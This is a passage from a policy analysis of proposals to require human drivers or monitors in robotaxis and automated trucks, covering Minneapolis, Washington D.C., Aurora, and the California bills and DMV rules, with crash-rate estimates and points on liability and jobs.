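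None of these rules would have helped the child in Santa Monica, because a remote supervisor cannot act fast enough. Only the software could have braked sooner or approached more slowly. NHTSA plans to set performance requirements and tests for how automated cars behave on the road, and Morrison hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. Testing whether a car stays out of a simulated fire scene, or remains stopped for a loading school bus, could prevent some of these failures before anyone has to answer a question or send a technician.

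## Laws that would put a person in driverless cars and trucks

While NHTSA works on its performance tests, some lawmakers want to require a person in the vehicle. Such a rule could prevent crashes, give the public somebody to hold responsible, or save jobs, but each of these effects needs separate evidence.

### The Minneapolis ordinance

In September 2026 four members of the Minneapolis city council, Robin Wonsley, Jamal Osman, Jason Chavez and Aurin Chowdhury, proposed an ordinance called Workers Drive Minneapolis. From October 2027 it would have required companies running driverless taxis to hold a city licence and to have a licensed driver in the driver's seat of every car (Timar-Wilcox, 2026, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*). The driver would have had "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" and earned at least the minimum wage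 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis* instead gives the minimum pay as the rate the city sets for ride-hailing drivers.

News accounts mention no training for these monitors, no limit on their hours and no check on whether they were watching the road. Training, hours and checks strongly affect q, the share of dangerous failures that a supervisor catches. The driver in Uber's Tempe crash also had a licence and full controls, but she was looking down.

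Supporters argued that nobody in an empty car could step in during an emergency. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* listed cars that had blocked emergency crews, passed school buses and driven through the middle of a police stop. A person at the wheel could have prevented many of these mistakes, which happened slowly and were easy to see. Opponents at a public hearing cited Waymo's claim that its cars have 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, according to Mass Transit's *There’s one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. That figure does not compare Waymo's driverless cars with Waymo cars that have a monitor aboard.

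Jobs were at least as important to the sponsors. Wonsley said that nearly 10,000 ride-hailing drivers in the city could lose income and that the rule would make robotaxi companies compete on equal terms with Uber and Lyft. In his veto letter, Mayor Jacob Frey objected that the ordinance did not address emergency response, liability, insurance or data reporting. He also cited drivers who had cancelled disabled passengers' rides because of a wheelchair or service animal, and fears of assault by drivers, FOX 9 reported. A person aboard can therefore harm passengers in ways that crash statistics do not record.

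The attempt to override the veto won seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Wonsley promised to try again.

The council had acted because Minnesota had no rules for driverless cars. State legislators considered opposite approaches in 2026 and passed neither. *H. F. No. 4216* (Sencer-Mura, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defined a "human safety operator" as a licensed person in the driver's seat and proposed an advisory board on the effects on workers and small businesses. An amendment to another bill, HF 3513, from the Minnesota House of Representatives, would have stopped cities from adding requirements for driverless cars. The City of Minneapolis (2026) wrote to the House transport committee to oppose that ban. If the legislature later adopts such a ban, a second Minneapolis ordinance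 could have no effect.

### What happens if Waymo stays away

Waymo called the ordinance a de facto ban. If it had kept the company out of the city, people would have made the same trips with human drivers. The table uses crash rates from the four-city study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The last row assumes a perfect monitor, who prevents all ten crashes that Waymo's cars may have mainly caused and causes no others.

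| Who drives | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4.06 |
| Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel | 1.28 |
| Waymo's cars with a perfect monitor | 1.08 |

A perfect monitor would prevent 0.2 crashes per million miles, while replacing a Waymo car with an average human driver would add about 2.8. On these figures, the ordinance would have increased the expected number of crashes if the chance of Waymo staying away was above about 7%. The company's reaction suggests the chance was much higher.

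The weak point of this calculation is the weather, because the four cities in the study have little or no snow. Unions representing ride-hailing drivers argue that driverless cars cannot cope with severe weather. Suppose that ice made Waymo's software fail ten times as often, that monitors caught half of the failures, and that human drivers crashed no more than before. The ordinance would then have reduced crashes unless the chance of Waymo staying away was above about 50%. Human drivers also crash more on ice, so the true threshold would be lower, but the result still depends heavily on p, the rate of dangerous failures without a supervisor, in a Minnesota winter.

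Waymo probably has the data to estimate it. The company has been testing cars in Minneapolis with drivers at the wheel since November 2025, so its logs should include a winter's takeovers. The city could ask for the number of miles driven on snow and ice, and for simulations of what each car would have done if the driver had not taken over. This information would give a first estimate of p and q. To estimate h, the rate of accidents that a supervisor causes, the city would also need to know how often a takeover itself led to a crash.

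In neighbouring St. Paul, the council chose to study driverless cars before making any rules. City staff will look at public transport, ride-hailing drivers, disabled passengers, public safety and emergency response, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. The council's president did not rule out requiring a human monitor. Published crash rates would leave her with the same gaps as Minneapolis, so it would be most useful to request the test logs.

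### Removing the safety driver in Washington, D.C.

The bill that a council committee in Washington, D.C., rejected in November 2026 would have removed the city's safety-driver requirement in stages, starting with driverless tests and moving to a limited passenger service by 2028. It would have capped the number of driverless cars at 800 across all companies, FOX 5 DC reported. Its sponsor, Charles Allen, argued that automated cars are never drunk or distracted and always follow traffic laws, but the school bus incidents in Austin show that they do not always follow the law.

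Waymo's 300,000 test miles in the city are too few for crash counts to show whether its cars are ready to drive alone there. At the crash rate of its driverless cars elsewhere, they would average only 0.4 crashes over that distance. The test drivers' takeovers would be more informative, as in Minneapolis.

The bill's cap would have offered less protection than it seems to. If 800 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would drive about 44 million miles a year. A hidden fault that caused one crash per million miles would then cause 44 crashes a year, compared with fewer than three in a fleet of 50. Starting with a small fleet and expanding only after a review would limit the damage from such a fault, while still giving regulators more evidence than supervised tests alone.

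### Aurora's observer

Aurora, which develops automated trucks, began a driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. A few weeks later PACCAR, which makes the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, and an observer who had been riding in the back on some trips moved to the driver's seat. The company insisted that the truck did not need the observer, who would not operate it, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can’t quit humans*.

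An observer who never touches the controls cannot prevent a sudden crash, however closely they watch the road. They might smell smoke or feel an unusual vibration and report it before a part failed completely. They could also help after a breakdown. They would have almost no chance of causing a crash, but any crash could injure one more person because they were on board.

An observer with working brakes would very likely use them if the truck were about to hit a queue of cars. If Aurora expected its observers to brake in an emergency, they were safety drivers and needed the same training and attention checks. Forbidding them to brake would have removed most of the safety benefit of having them in that seat. PACCAR may have had reasons other than preventing crashes, such as concern about its own liability. To estimate how much the observer improved safety, a regulator would need to know how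 the prototype parts could fail and whether a person would notice a failure before the truck's sensors detected it.

The observer also affects how to interpret Aurora's safety record. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company passed 100,000 driverless miles on public roads. Miles with an observer aboard are good evidence about driverless trucks only if the observer never intervened, so Aurora would need to publish the number of interventions along with the mileage.

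### Rare crashes and ordinary miles

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truck drivers, told the US transport department in October 2025 that rare, severe crashes "cannot be ruled out by accumulating ordinary on-road miles". It asked instead for tests in defined scenarios, structured safety arguments and independent review, according to Land Line's *OOIDA tells regulators to pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle hype* (2025). OOIDA's members could lose their jobs to driverless trucks, but its statistical argument is sound for a fleet as small as Aurora's. Even if Aurora had no severe crash in its first 100,000 miles, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be 30 per million miles.

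The objection becomes weaker as fleets grow. Suppose human truck drivers have one severe crash every 50 million miles. A company would need to drive 150 million miles without a severe crash to show, at the same level of confidence, that its trucks were no worse. Aurora plans to run more than 200 driverless trucks. If 200 of them each covered 1,000 miles a day, they would drive that far in about two years, provided the software stayed much the same.

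By the same argument, it is even harder to prove that a person in the cab helps. If a supervisor halved that rate of one severe crash per 50 million miles, a researcher would need more than two billion miles with supervisors, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OOIDA's demand for scenario tests should therefore apply to human supervisors too. A company could have its observers sit through several hours of uneventful driving, then give them the same simulated tyre failures and stopped traffic as the software, and measure how many crashes they prevented.

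### Inspections, breakdowns and help after a crash

A truck driver also inspects the vehicle before a trip. Lu and colleagues describe a crash near Chilliwack, British Columbia, in November 2024, in which a wheel came off a dump truck and hit an oncoming SUV. They conclude that a proper inspection would have prevented it. However, requiring a person in the cab does not ensure a proper inspection, and a mechanic could do one at the depot. A driver has a clearer advantage on a long trip, because they can stop to check whether a wheel or the load has worked loose.

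When a truck stops on the shoulder of a highway, federal rules require the driver to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, with one about 10 feet from the truck and one about 100 feet away in each direction. A truck with no one aboard cannot do this. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The federal truck safety agency refused in December 2024, saying the request was too broad and lacked monitoring controls. Aurora sued, then announced in October 2025 that the transport department had given it permission, and dropped the case.

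OOIDA had objected that beacons would not work for a truck that stopped within 500 feet of a curve, and that a fault could disable the lights as well as the truck. At 65 mph a car covers 500 feet in about five seconds, so a driver coming out of the bend would have little time to react. A person could place a triangle before the bend, where approaching drivers would see it sooner. But walking along the shoulder is dangerous, and the beacons start working at once. To compare the two, regulators would need to know how often vehicles hit stopped trucks with each kind of warning.

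After a crash, an uninjured person in the truck could call an ambulance, tell firefighters what the truck was carrying or give first aid. Remote staff could do all of this except give first aid. On an empty road at night, where the next vehicle may be several minutes away, first aid from the person on board could save a life, though it would not lower the accident rate. None of the p, q and h figures would include this benefit.

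### California's truck bills and rules

The California legislature passed AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024. Both bills would have required a human safety operator in automated trucks weighing more than about 4.5 tonnes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that existing law already allowed state agencies to regulate the trucks.

A trained operator could sometimes do more on a highway than in a city. A truck travelling at 65 mph would reach a stationary obstacle 300 metres ahead in about ten seconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 84 metres to stop, so an attentive operator would have about seven seconds to notice that the software was not slowing down and press the brake. But operators' attention also fades most easily on long, straight highways.

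The operator would also need rest. Lu and colleagues report that Aurora has tested a 1,000-mile route that takes longer than a human driver may legally work. At 60 mph, the trip takes almost 17 hours. Under a rule like California's, the truck would have to stop overnight, change operators on the way or carry two people. Any of these would remove much of the commercial reason for automating the truck.

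The rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) completed in 2026 follow a different approach. In the first phase of testing, a test driver must watch the road, the vehicle's response and the software, and be able to take over immediately. A company can later apply to test and operate without a driver. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains the limits on driverless heavy trucks:

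- They may use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and fuel stations. The DMV gave the complexity of residential streets, school zones and city centres as its reason.
- They may not carry hazardous materials that require a warning placard.
- They may carry company staff, business partners and independent assessors as passengers for tests and demonstrations, but not members of the public.

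These limits reduce either p or the harm from a crash, without relying on anybody's attention. The DMV dropped a plan to make companies list every local road they would use, after the companies objected that updating the lists would be a burden. Dropping the plan was reasonable if the DMV checks the routes in other ways, but without a list it may be harder to notice a truck taking an unnecessary shortcut past a school.

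The new reporting rules are more questionable. Companies used to report every time a test driver switched off the automation or the system switched itself off, including routine and precautionary cases. The DMV found that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. They also made a company with cautious drivers look worse than one with careless drivers. Companies must now report takeovers only when a malfunction or degradation prevents the automated system from driving reliably.

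If companies read this narrowly, they could leave out cases in which everything worked as designed but the design was wrong. Uber's software in Tempe was working as designed when it failed to predict that Elaine Herzberg would cross the road. If the safety driver had braked in time, a rule like this might not have required Uber to report the takeover. Yet an analyst would need such takeovers most to estimate q. The DMV could require companies to replay every takeover and report those in which the vehicle would probably have crashed, whatever the cause.

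### Somebody to answer for a crash

A person in the driver's seat gives police and victims somebody to question at the scene, but doesn't ensure that the right party is held responsible. After the crash in Tempe, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, although Uber had switched off the car's emergency brakes and rarely checked its recordings. A monitor earning the minimum wage also could not pay for a victim's medical care. If a monitor makes it easier to blame an individual, a company may have less reason to fix its software.

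Lawmakers could deal with responsibility directly by making the company answerable for how its vehicles drive and requiring it to have enough insurance. The rejected Washington bill included protections for people in crashes with automated vehicles. Waymo told a Financial Times columnist that it would be responsible for whatever liability the law imposed on it for a collision, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much liability to impose. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the columnist that companies should have to explain exactly what their human staff do and why they think the arrangement is safe. A court would find that explanation more useful than the name of a licence holder.

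### Keeping jobs

The Minneapolis rule would have created few monitoring jobs. A fleet of 100 robotaxis running 16 hours a day would need about 280 full-time monitors, compared with nearly 10,000 ride-hailing drivers in the city. The ordinance would have protected far more jobs by keeping Waymo away than it would have created by making Waymo hire monitors. Some supporters may have wanted to keep Waymo away, but Wonsley denied that the ordinance was a ban. A ban would also have meant giving up whatever safety benefit the cars offer.

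The two aims also conflict in the design of the job. A city that wanted to create as many jobs as possible would require little more than a driving licence, whereas one that wanted to prevent crashes would require training, short shifts and cameras, and might reject many applicants. At $20 an hour, 280 monitors would cost almost $12 million a year. If each car covered 150 miles a day and crashed at the rate in the insurance institute's study, the monitors would have about one crash a year to prevent. The money would probably prevent more crashes if it were spent on safer junctions.

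*Autonomous Trucking*, a white paper from the University of California, Davis, draws on earlier research and interviews with experts to conclude that people will still design, test, supervise and maintain automated trucks, whether in the vehicle, at a depot or remotely. It predicts that driver assistance will spread faster than driverless trucks, and recommends using it to make existing jobs safer and keep drivers in the industry. The paper gives good reason to think that trucking would still need workers without a driver in every cab, but a depot may need far fewer mechanics than it once had drivers.

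Lu and colleagues propose a compromise in which a human driver leads a convoy of automated trucks. They base their case partly on 53 serious crashes in North America, attributing 31 to truck drivers and 13 to other road users. Because they chose the crashes from investigation reports and news stories, and give no mileage, these shares cannot show how often convoys would crash. A lead driver could keep the whole convoy off an icy road, but could do little about a burst tyre three trucks back. A lead driver who fell asleep might endanger every truck behind. Three of every four driving jobs would still disappear if each convoy had four trucks.

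Other measures can help workers without requiring anyone to supervise a machine. The Davis paper recommends investing in retraining, and the Washington bill would have given ride-hailing drivers and robotaxi maintenance workers the right to organise. Allen also expected driverless cars to bring the city new revenue. A 50-cent charge per trip on a service with 20,000 trips a day would raise about $3.7 million a year, or $370 for each of 10,000 drivers. That would pay for a short course but replace only a small part of a lost income.
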